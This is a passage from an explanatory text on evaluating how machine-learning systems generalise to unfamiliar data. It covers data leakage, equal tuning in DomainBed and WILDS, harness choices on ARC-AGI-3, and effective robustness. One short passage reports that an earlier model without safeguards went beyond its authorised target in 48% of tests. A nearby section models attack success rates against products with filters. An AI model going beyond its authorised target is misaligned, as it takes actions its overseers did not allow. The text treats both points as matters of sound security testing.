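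He also checked how much the classifier's weights depended on individual datasets. If feature *j* has weight $w_j$ after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ after training without dataset *i*, its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means that the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. A value far below 1, or a negative one, means that its usefulness depends on a particular dataset. Depending on the language model, between 28% and 44% of the most influential features relied on a particular dataset in this way.

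Pooling scores across datasets could also explain the drop in AUC. A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets. A different classifier scored each one, and if one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when both rank their own prompts well. But accuracy on individual datasets doesn't depend on pooling, and it fell too. On the six datasets with their own test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the classifier had not trained on that dataset. Datasets with a single label don't explain the whole gap either, since it averaged 12.5 points over five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and benign prompts.

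Leaving out a dataset only guarantees that the classifier itself hasn't trained on it. The underlying language model may have trained on the same public dataset, and the classifier's training data may include near-identical prompts from other datasets. The method also requires retraining the classifier, so it suits comparisons between training methods but not between finished products.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a source. *CFM-Bench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict how radio signals travel. Two measurements taken a millisecond apart on the same drone flight are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the test items into the training data. The benchmark therefore keeps each flight, walking route and measurement session whole, and leaves a one-metre gap between training and test areas on a simulated street map. One of its tests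 uses an unseen vehicle in a simulated town where the training vehicles also drove, so it measures performance on a new vehicle and can't support a claim about new towns.

### Dates, generated variants and private tests

Testers of finished systems have to find data that no developer could have used. The table compares the main ways of doing this with the two methods above.

| Method | What it guarantees | How it can fail |
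|---|---|---|
| Leaving out whole sources | The part of the system under the researcher's control has not trained on the source | Other sources contain similar items; an underlying model has already seen the source |
| Items dated after training | The items did not exist when training ended | New items repeat old ones; developers update the system; the system finds the answers online |
| Freshly generated variants | The exact wording or numbers are almost certainly new | The pattern is familiar; the variants are harder or easier than the originals |
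| Private test sets | Developers can't download the items | Testing a hosted system sends it the items; outsiders can't check them for mistakes |
| Synthetic distortions | The shift is rare in ordinary data | Developers train on the distortion; it destroys the information needed to answer |

Choosing questions by date keeps them out of every system's training data only if the tester goes by the latest training cutoff. If training ended in January for one model and in July for another, questions written in April are new to the first model but possibly not to the second. A fair test would use questions written after July, and after any later update to either model.

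Testers can generate fresh items by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem, or by running a simulator again with new random settings, as Gao and colleagues do for one of their six sources of data. If a system does much worse on the variants than on the originals, it may have memorised the originals, or the new numbers may have made the sums harder. Testers can check whether the variants are harder by giving both versions to people, or to a model that has seen neither.

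None of these precautions makes an item OOD. A new exam question on the usual syllabus is unseen but still in-distribution, even if it is kept secret. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how much we can learn from unseen items alone. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. One copy trained on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test questions for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

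| Benchmark | No further training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

They summarise such results by the oracle performance gap, where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test questions and $P_{\text{train}}$ that of the other copy:

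$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}.$$

The gap was below 1% on all four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that we can no longer learn much about generalisation by splitting questions into training and test sets.

Their results also allow a narrower reading, that seeing the test questions did little harm under reinforcement learning but could do a lot under another training method. When they instead trained the same model to imitate written answers, it scored 64.2% on MATH after training on the test questions and 42.0%, about 35% lower, after training on worked solutions to the training questions. The test questions were the same, so the training method accounts for much of the difference between this gap and the one under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own correct answers and may give it little opportunity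 to memorise a question. On either reading, the benchmarks' test questions closely resemble their training questions, so they can't measure performance on anything very different.

### Using a drop in accuracy as proof

Testers can't directly check that a test is OOD for a closed model, because its developer keeps the training data secret. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried an indirect check for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In their benchmark, models must say whether an image contains a given object. They took photographs from four public collections and used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched the name of an object in it. They flagged an image-object pair as potentially OOD if the score was very low or if another object's name matched the image better. Pairs flagged by both models went into the "hard" set,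 and pairs flagged by only one went into the "simple" set. People then checked a sample.

Most of the objects are everyday things that are marginal to the scene or look unusual. Lin and colleagues argue that models learn these cases poorly because they learn mainly from text about the main objects in a picture. GPT-4o answered 92% of the ID questions correctly, 73% of the simple OOD questions and 65% of the hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

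Their case that the data are OOD has three steps:

1. They found 50 open models with published training data that included COCO, one of the four photograph collections. They applied their selection rule to COCO's training images and checked whether any text attached to each image in a model's training data mentioned the flagged object. A model passed if the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of objects mentioned was at most 5%. Of the 50 models, 49 passed, from which they infer that at least 89% of comparable models would.
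2. The benchmark itself uses COCO's validation images. They compared the flagged pairs from the two sets of images by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the average features of two samples. It was small enough for them to treat the two sets as one distribution, so they carried the first result over to the benchmark.
3. For closed models they looked at behaviour. Accuracy fell significantly between the ID and OOD questions, and the size of the fall was within the range they had seen for open models.

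The third step risks being circular. Unfamiliar data often reduce accuracy, but so do small or half-hidden objects, even when a model has seen many of them. Lin and colleagues maintain that their items differ from ordinary hard examples, but a fall in accuracy isn't enough to distinguish the two. If the fall is part of the evidence that the data are OOD, the claim that closed models do badly on OOD data becomes hard to refute, because a closed model's success would suggest that the data weren't OOD for that model.

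Lin and colleagues tried selecting the benchmark's items with one, two, three and four scoring models. Most of the systems they tested did worst on the items selected with two, and they took this as a sign that those items came closest to the true OOD data. The benchmark's scores are therefore low partly because they chose the selection method that produced low scores.

Their first step avoids this problem because it uses training data rather than accuracy. If closed models learn from similar data, this step gives some reason to think the items are OOD for them too. But the result depends heavily on the 5% limit. With a 2% limit, only 27 of the 50 models passed, and the inferred share fell from 89% to 39%. Also, 13 of the 50 models come from two generations of one family, InternVL, and probably share much of their training data, so the 50 models are not independent evidence.

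A more basic objection is that the first step can count familiar objects as unseen. If a photograph of a kitchen has a bottle in the background that no caption mentions, the pair is "unseen" by this measure even if the model has trained on a million captioned photographs of bottles. Lin and colleagues have shown that models rarely received text about these particular objects in these particular images, but not that such objects are unfamiliar to the models.

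Evidence that doesn't rely on the tested models' scores would help to avoid this circular reasoning. Testers could ask people the same questions under the same conditions to find out which are hard for everybody. They could also train an open model on other items of the same kind, as in the LAION-C experiment. If its accuracy recovered almost completely, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation for the low scores than missing information.

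### Grading tests by distance from the training data

Familiarity is often a matter of degree, but the methods so far sort data into familiar and unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues built a graded test from 44,785 problems. They converted each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped the embeddings into clusters with the k-means algorithm. They trained models on the 2,000 problems nearest to the centre of a cluster and tested them on problems at different distances from that centre. They report that models with high scores on ordinary benchmarks struggle when the test problems differ from the training problems in this way.

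A graded test can show whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses at some distance. It also needs a check on difficulty, because the more distant problems may be harder. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues sorted problems from MATH into five levels of difficulty and trained one model on each. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, while models trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones, yet their average scores across all five levels were nearly identical. Reporting accuracy by distance within each level of difficulty would therefore be better than reporting one average.

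The distances also depend on the embedding, which may put two problems about trains close together even though one needs algebra and the other only addition. A grade also applies to only one set of training data, so the same problem may be near for one system and far for another that trained on different data. A tester who has both sets can keep only the problems that are far from both. For closed models, the tester has to use a public collection as a stand-in, as Li, Klein and colleagues did with LAION, and assume that the undisclosed training data resemble it.

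### Stating what each system has seen

When testers can't make a test equally new to every system, they can at least report which test data each system has been exposed to. Gao and colleagues require every result on their benchmark to come with a data-exposure statement, which lists the data used to develop the model and any maps, sites, measurement sessions, flights or vehicles that data shares with the test. If a developer had access to a test flight, or even to unpublished measurements from it, the result goes into a separate "test-exposed" group. Developers must not use the test data to choose settings or to calculate the averages for rescaling inputs, since both can leak information even if the model never trains on the test items.

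Such statements depend on the developer's honesty and record-keeping, and many developers of commercial models disclose very little. Their results need a third group, for unknown exposure, because silence is no evidence that a system hasn't seen the data. For the two email agents, the statements might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Question | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Has it trained on the association's emails? | No | No |
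| Has it trained on emails from other tenants? | Yes, about 40,000 | Not disclosed |
| When did its training end? | March | August |
| When did tenants write the test emails? | September | September |
| Did the vendor see any test emails beforehand? | No | 20, as examples |

The September emails are too recent for either agent to have trained on them, apart from the 20 that vendor B received. The testers can drop those 20 for both agents and use the rest to decide which agent sorts the association's emails better. They still can't claim that one generalises better, because tenants' emails are familiar to A and may or may not be familiar to B (second row).

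## Holding tuning, tools and computing power equal

Even if the September emails are equally new to both agents, agent A may sort more of them correctly for reasons largely unrelated to generalisation. Its vendor may have tried 500 settings while agent B's vendor tried five, or A may spend ten times as long on each email. Testers can attribute a difference to one cause only if the other causes are the same for both systems, or if they know how much those causes matter. Gao and colleagues name five things to match: the data splits, what each system observes, the target answers, the metric and the rules for adapting a system to the task.

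### Equal tuning in DomainBed

Researchers learned how much tuning matters from work on domain generalisation. In this setting, a model trains on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and is then tested on a new one, such as sketches. Researchers had published results for more than thirty special training algorithms, but with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. The obvious baseline was ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training data and minimises the average error.

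Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a software package that runs every method under the same conditions. They compared ERM with eight rivals on seven image datasets. For each method and each test domain, they followed the same steps:

1. They drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate.
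2. They trained a model with each combination on the other domains, holding back 20% of the images.
3. They picked one of the 20 models by a fixed rule.
4. They measured its accuracy on the test domain.

They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices and trained 45,900 networks in all. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven datasets, for three rules.

| Rule for picking the model | ERM | Best rival | Worst rival |
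|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on held-back images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| Most accurate when each training domain is left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Most accurate on images from the test domain (the "oracle" rule) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 68.2 |

The best rival method beat ERM by less than one point under every rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, but that comparison is weaker evidence because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and more varied training images than most earlier researchers. They acknowledge that some rival methods might also benefit from these improvements.

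Giving every method 20 trials still somewhat favours methods with few hyperparameters. A method with many has more combinations to explore, so the same 20 trials cover less of its range.

### Why choosing a model on target data leaks the answer

The oracle rule isn't a fair way to measure generalisation, because it uses labelled data from the domain that is supposed to be unseen. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. On this dataset, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), one of the eight rivals, scored 51.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its model on the training domains and 70.2% when they used the oracle rule. ERM scored 52.0% and 58.5% respectively. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would report a gain of 18 points. With the same rule for both, IRM is level with ERM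 when models are chosen on the training domains and about 12 points ahead under the oracle rule.

Let $h_\lambda$ be the model trained with hyperparameters $\lambda$, and let $\lambda_p$ be the choice that looks best on held-back training data. The leak is the extra accuracy that comes from choosing on the target distribution $q$ instead:

$$L = \max_\lambda A_q(h_\lambda) - A_q(h_{\lambda_p}) \ge 0.$$

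In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this leak at between 0.07 and 1.26 points for ERM-style tuning on two larger datasets. For comparison, the best rival in DomainBed led ERM by only 0.2 points under the training-domain rule. When they required one choice of hyperparameters to serve three test domains, the leak fell to between 0.04 and 0.72 points. Some fall was inevitable, since a single choice can't do better on average than the best choice for each domain.

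Researchers can leak target data without using the oracle rule. Yu and colleagues point out that someone may narrow the hyperparameter range after seeing test results, then run DomainBed's procedure correctly within that range. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory, because researchers observe the same "unseen" domain many times over a benchmark's life. This is strictly right, but a researcher who looks at the test results once at the end learns much less about the domain than one who tunes on every result.

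### Fixed splits and metrics in WILDS

Koh and colleagues left researchers fewer of these choices. Each WILDS dataset comes with an official split, a metric and a default network, and a shared software package loads the data and calculates the score. Most importantly, WILDS provides a separate OOD validation set. In the wildlife photo dataset, the training, validation and test images come from different cameras, so researchers can tune a model for unfamiliar cameras without using images from the test cameras.

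Results from DomainBed and WILDS differ on which validation data work best. On DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got higher accuracy by validating on the training domains than by leaving out a domain. On WILDS, Koh and colleagues did as well or better with an OOD validation set than with an in-distribution one. They suggest that the results may differ because WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, whereas DomainBed's domains are few and sometimes very different from one another. Whichever validation data are used, a fair comparison applies the same selection rule to all methods.

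ERM was hard to beat here too, with the best score on eight of the ten datasets when Koh and colleagues compared it with three other methods. The largest exception was a dataset of online comments, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised accuracy in that group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The other two methods also gained about ten points there, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to sampling rather than to the algorithms. Their software sampled comments about minority groups more often for those methods.

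A drop in accuracy may also occur just because the new test images are harder. Models trained to find wheat heads in European fields scored 49.6% on images of North American fields. To account for this possibility, Koh and colleagues trained other models on a mixture of European and North American images, and these scored 63.3% on North American images. Since both scores use test images from the same source, the 13.7-point gap is better evidence of a distribution shift than a comparison between the two continents would be.

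### What later researchers changed

DomainBed's models start from a network already trained to label ImageNet photographs. Yu and colleagues found that this pretraining can matter more than the training domains. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and training the whole network gave 65.5%, so much of the accuracy came from ImageNet. When the network had instead been pretrained on images without labels, the figures were 43.4% and 57.3%.

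They recommend starting from such label-free networks, or from scratch, and testing each model on several domains. When they reran ten methods this way, one fell from third place to eighth and another rose from seventh to second. Only 0.7 points separate fifth place from ninth in the new ranking, so some of these moves may be noise. Equal conditions removed most of the claimed gains over ordinary training (ERM), but SWAD came first both times, 3.3 points ahead of ERM.

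Results that follow "the DomainBed protocol" aren't necessarily comparable, because they can start from different pre-trained networks. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, while *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) uses CLIP's network, pre-trained on web images. A method's advantage can also depend on how much of the network it trains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points with most of the network frozen. In a test on photographs with the whole network trained, its method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%, although scores that high leave little room for any method to show an advantage.

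### Settings of a finished system

Buyers of a finished system don't choose how it was trained, but testers still have to decide how to run it. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles designed to be solvable by people, publishes its rules for these decisions. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and is scored on how few actions it takes compared with people.

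| Condition | How it can change the score | ARC Prize's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | A model may do better if it can reason for longer before each action | Test several levels and explain any omission |
| Tools | A model that can run code may write a program to solve the game | No tools unless declared; no web search, which could leak hidden tasks |
| Repeated runs | Reporting the best of several runs raises the score | One run, with no averaging |
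| Spending | A larger budget allows more reasoning and more attempts | Costs at retail prices, with a cap of $10,000 per run |

Retries are easy to overlook. ARC Prize's harness, the software that presents tasks to a system and collects its answers, prompts a model again if its structured answer is invalid. A harness that instead counted every invalid answer as a failure would penalise models that produce the right move but format it badly.

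Some systems also adapt during the test. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues note in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that domain generalisation forbids this, so a model that adjusts itself to the test images has an advantage over its rivals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "refinement loops", in which a language system works on one task repeatedly, using feedback to improve its answer. Such systems can fairly be compared with one another, but a comparison with a model that answers once has to state the difference.

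### One model with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for OpenAI's flagship model, 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to keep their hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

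| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

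ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from any provider through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with the context-management features its provider built for it. It calls the Standard score the like-for-like comparison, and argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

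The harness also changes how much reasoning effort appears to matter. Across effort levels, Astra's scores span 45 points in the Standard harness but only about three in the Provider Adapter. The headline scores differ by 37.2 points but come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the gap between harnesses is 35.9 points. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences, such as that between 98.4% and 98.6%, mean little. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's policy allows, and a spending cap makes a comparison fairer only if it applies to every system.

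Many readers saw a less careful comparison. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The 92.1-point difference combines two changes:

$$99.9 - 7.8 = \underbrace{(62.7 - 7.8)}_{\text{new model: } 54.9} + \underbrace{(99.9 - 62.7)}_{\text{new harness: } 37.2}.$$

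The first part is a fair comparison of the models in the Standard harness. The second part applies only to Astra, because another model may gain more or less from the Provider Adapter. A full comparison also needs Sol's score on the same hidden games with the Provider Adapter.

### The model alone or the whole product

Filters create the same problem for security tests. Suppose attacks succeed against a model at a rate $\alpha_{\text{model}}$ when nothing protects it, and its filters miss a share $m$ of those successful attacks. Then

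$$\alpha_{\text{product}} = m \cdot \alpha_{\text{model}}.$$

In an invented example, attacks succeed against model A 30% of the time and its filters miss 20% of those attacks, so 6% succeed against the full product. Attacks succeed against model B 10% of the time and its filters miss 80% of those, so 8% succeed against the full product. Model B is more resistant than model A, but adding the filters reverses the ranking. A table that lists A without filters (30%) and B with them (8%) would make B look almost four times as safe, which is wrong for both the models and the products.

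Which boundary to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. The housing association is buying a complete product, so it should test the agents with their filters on. A company that plans to build its own product won't have those filters, so it needs to know how the model behaves without them. Testers should also report how often filters block harmless requests, and remember that $m$ may rise once attackers learn to evade the filters.

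Even a developer's own results can leave it unclear whether an improvement comes from the model or its safeguards. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target in 48% of tests, compared with 0% for Astra. This is a comparison of models only if Astra also ran without safeguards. Otherwise, some of the improvement may come from the safeguards.

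### Same settings for all, or each system at its best

Two months before Astra's launch, OpenAI argued for letting each system use its best settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, describes how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the lower score came from a setup that its customers would rarely choose.

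Identical settings can favour some systems over others. For example, a minimal harness suits models that write good notes and handicaps models trained to rely on stored reasoning. But if each system is tuned to perform at its best, the results depend on who does the tuning. A developer has an incentive to spend far more time tuning its own model than a rival's, and DomainBed's equal hyperparameter search was meant to solve this problem.

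A strong harness can also hide differences between models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize has not endorsed the 99.95% figure, and a different harness may have given the model different help. If the figure holds up, Opus 5 and Astra have almost the same best score but are more than 30 points apart in the Standard harness. A buyer might care about the best scores, and a researcher comparing models might care about the Standard ones.

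Testers also need to limit what counts as a setting. Noqta, a technology blog, reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet would allow general API features that any customer can use, but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark. It also reports that an older Claude model, using a harness tuned to particular games, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. The report is second-hand, but the distinction is sensible because a score achieved with help specific to one game is weak evidence of performance on new ones.

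ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them separately. Testers who follow this approach should also let every developer tune on the same public tasks, with the same number of trials, and set a deadline for finalising the settings before the hidden test begins.

### Plotting score against cost

A system may score higher simply because it costs more to run. In its 2025 results, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark, for $2.20 per task. A refinement system built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% for $30 per task, almost 14 times the price. Neither is better at every budget, so a buyer has to weigh score against price, and a ranking by score alone would leave out the price.

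The remedy is to run each system at several effort levels and plot the results, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does by joining the points for each model. If setting $k$ of system $s$ costs $c_{s,k}$ and scores $S_{s,k}$, its best score within a budget $b$ is

$$F_s(b) = \max_{k:\, c_{s,k} \le b} S_{s,k}.$$

One system is better at every budget if its curve is never below the other's and is sometimes above it. For Astra, the Provider Adapter is better in this sense. Its cheapest run cost about $17,300 and scored 98.6%, while the Standard harness's cheapest run cost about $26,100 and scored 62.7%. In both harnesses, the run at maximum reasoning effort was the cheapest, perhaps because the model needed fewer actions to finish each game.

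Prices are an imperfect measure of computing power, since a vendor can cut them without changing the model. Older results are easier to compare with newer ones if reports include the time taken and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

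## Separating robustness to new data from general accuracy

Two systems tested under identical conditions can score differently on new data simply because one is better at the task everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one classifier that scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points to the shift and the first lost only five. Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust, but to justify that they need to know how much accuracy an ordinary model loses to the same shift.

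### Accuracy on the line

One way to find out is to plot many models' ID accuracy against their OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) did this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line, so a model's ID accuracy almost determined its OOD accuracy. Training for longer, using more of the same data or changing the hyperparameters moved a model along the line but not off it.

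The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, with both axes rescaled.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of ImageNet's collection process | 219 | 0.996 |
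| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, after pre-training on ImageNet | Photos from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos only | Photos from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

For other shifts, a linear fit to ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy poorly. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44.

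They offer a simplified model of why a line appears at all. Take two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and inputs with *d* features that scatter around the point μy with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new data, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

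$$\Phi^{-1}(A_q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_p) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. The last term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the shift. If Δ was drawn independently of the classifiers, the term shrinks roughly as 1/√*d*, so with many features every classifier ends up near the line.

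This independence can fail when extra training data contains information about the shift, which may lift a model above the line, or when an adversary who knows the models chooses a Δ that hurts some of them much more than others. The linear fit can also weaken when the noise has a different pattern of correlations from the images. When Miller and colleagues gave their random noise the same pattern of correlations as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

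### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what the line predicts. To calculate it, a researcher first needs a set of baseline models that have had no special robustness training. Accuracies can't go above 100%, so the researcher converts them with the logit function, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and fits a line to the results:

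$$\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad \text{logit}(\text{OOD}) = w\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}) + b.$$

(Miller and colleagues used Φ⁻¹, which has a very similar effect.) Write expit for the function that turns a logit back into an accuracy. The effective robustness of a system *h* is then

$$\text{ER}(h) = A_q(h) - \text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(A_p(h)) + b\big).$$

Suppose the baseline models give w = 1 and b = −0.5. With these values the shift multiplies every model's odds of a right answer by e^−0.5, or about 0.607. For two invented systems:

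| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| ID odds | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Predicted OOD odds | 2.43 to 1 | 5.46 to 1 |
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 70.8% | 84.5% |
| Actual OOD accuracy | 72% | 82% |
| Effective robustness | +1.2 points | −2.5 points |

B is ten points more accurate on the new data but has lower effective robustness. The simple drop from ID to OOD accuracy does not show this, because both systems lose eight points. An ordinary model would lose 9.2 points if its ID accuracy were 80%, but only 5.5 if it were 90%.

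These figures depend on the fit. If b were −0.4, the fit would predict a score of 72.8% for A, and A's effective robustness would be −0.8 points. If b were −0.6, A's effective robustness would be +3.3 points. In both cases it stays at least three points above B's, so the comparison between A and B depends less on the fit than the claim that A beats an ordinary model. Changing the baseline models alone can shift b, so a published effective robustness figure needs the list of baselines next to it.

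### Which number serves which decision

| Decision | Number to use | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which system to buy for data like the new test data | OOD accuracy | B |
| Which training method to study further | Effective robustness | A |
| Whether to add a robustness technique to an existing model | Change in that model's OOD accuracy | Needs a test with and without the technique |

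A buyer has no reason to prefer A, which makes 28 errors per hundred new items to B's 18.

A researcher might prefer A's method because it could be applied to a stronger model. If A's ID accuracy rose to 90% and its distance from the line stayed the same on the logit scale, its OOD accuracy would be about 85.3%, higher than B's. But that distance may shrink as accuracy rises. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which pre-trained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as they trained on the new task.

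Taori and colleagues call the third row of the table relative robustness. They introduced it because a technique can raise effective robustness while making a model worse. They tested classifiers on short runs of nearly identical video frames and scored each run by its worst frame. On one of their two video datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network without adversarial training. They were above the line mainly because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far.

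Few techniques did well on either measure. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them robust, and found that these features gave little or no benefit on unmodified photographs from new sources. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped on several shifts, and it did not help reliably. One model trained on 300 million Google images gained 1.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on the same images lost 0.23. Effective robustness also depends on the shift. Across models, the correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24.

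### The CLIP comparison

CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, seemed to be a major exception. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) list gains in effective robustness of 6% to 74% on shifted versions of ImageNet. To find the cause, they tested the effects of the captions and the images separately. A model trained with captions on 463,622 ImageNet photographs was not robust, but one trained without captions on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs, was. They concluded that the robustness came from the training data.

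All of these gains are relative to ImageNet accuracy, and ImageNet is in-distribution only for models trained on it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set for all of them. When ImageNet was the ID test set, the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models over most of the range, so the YFCC models looked more robust. When the ID test set was drawn from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models looked more robust, even though the models and their OOD scores were the same.

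The reversal happens because a model does relatively badly on an ID test drawn from a different source than its training data. The line then predicts a low OOD accuracy for the model, which the model exceeds. As a result, the group of models trained on a different source from the ID test will seem robust.

Shi and colleagues therefore use one ID test for each training source. If a model scores *x* on the first and *y* on the second, its predicted OOD accuracy and effective robustness are

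$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big), \qquad \text{ER}_2(h) = A_q(h) - \beta(x,y).$$

The fit is now a plane instead of a line. To fit it, the researchers also trained models on mixtures of the two sources, which gave 103 models for ImageNet and YFCC and 107 for ImageNet and LAION. The mean error in the table is the average distance between predicted and actual OOD accuracy, in percentage points.

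| Sources | New test data | Mean error, one ID test | Mean error, two ID tests | R², one | R², two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet-V2 | 1.44 | 0.54 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| | ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and so on) | 2.55 | 1.30 | 0.879 | 0.965 |
| | ImageNet-Sketch | 1.56 | 1.31 | 0.928 | 0.945 |
| | ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 2.60 | 1.98 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet-V2 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
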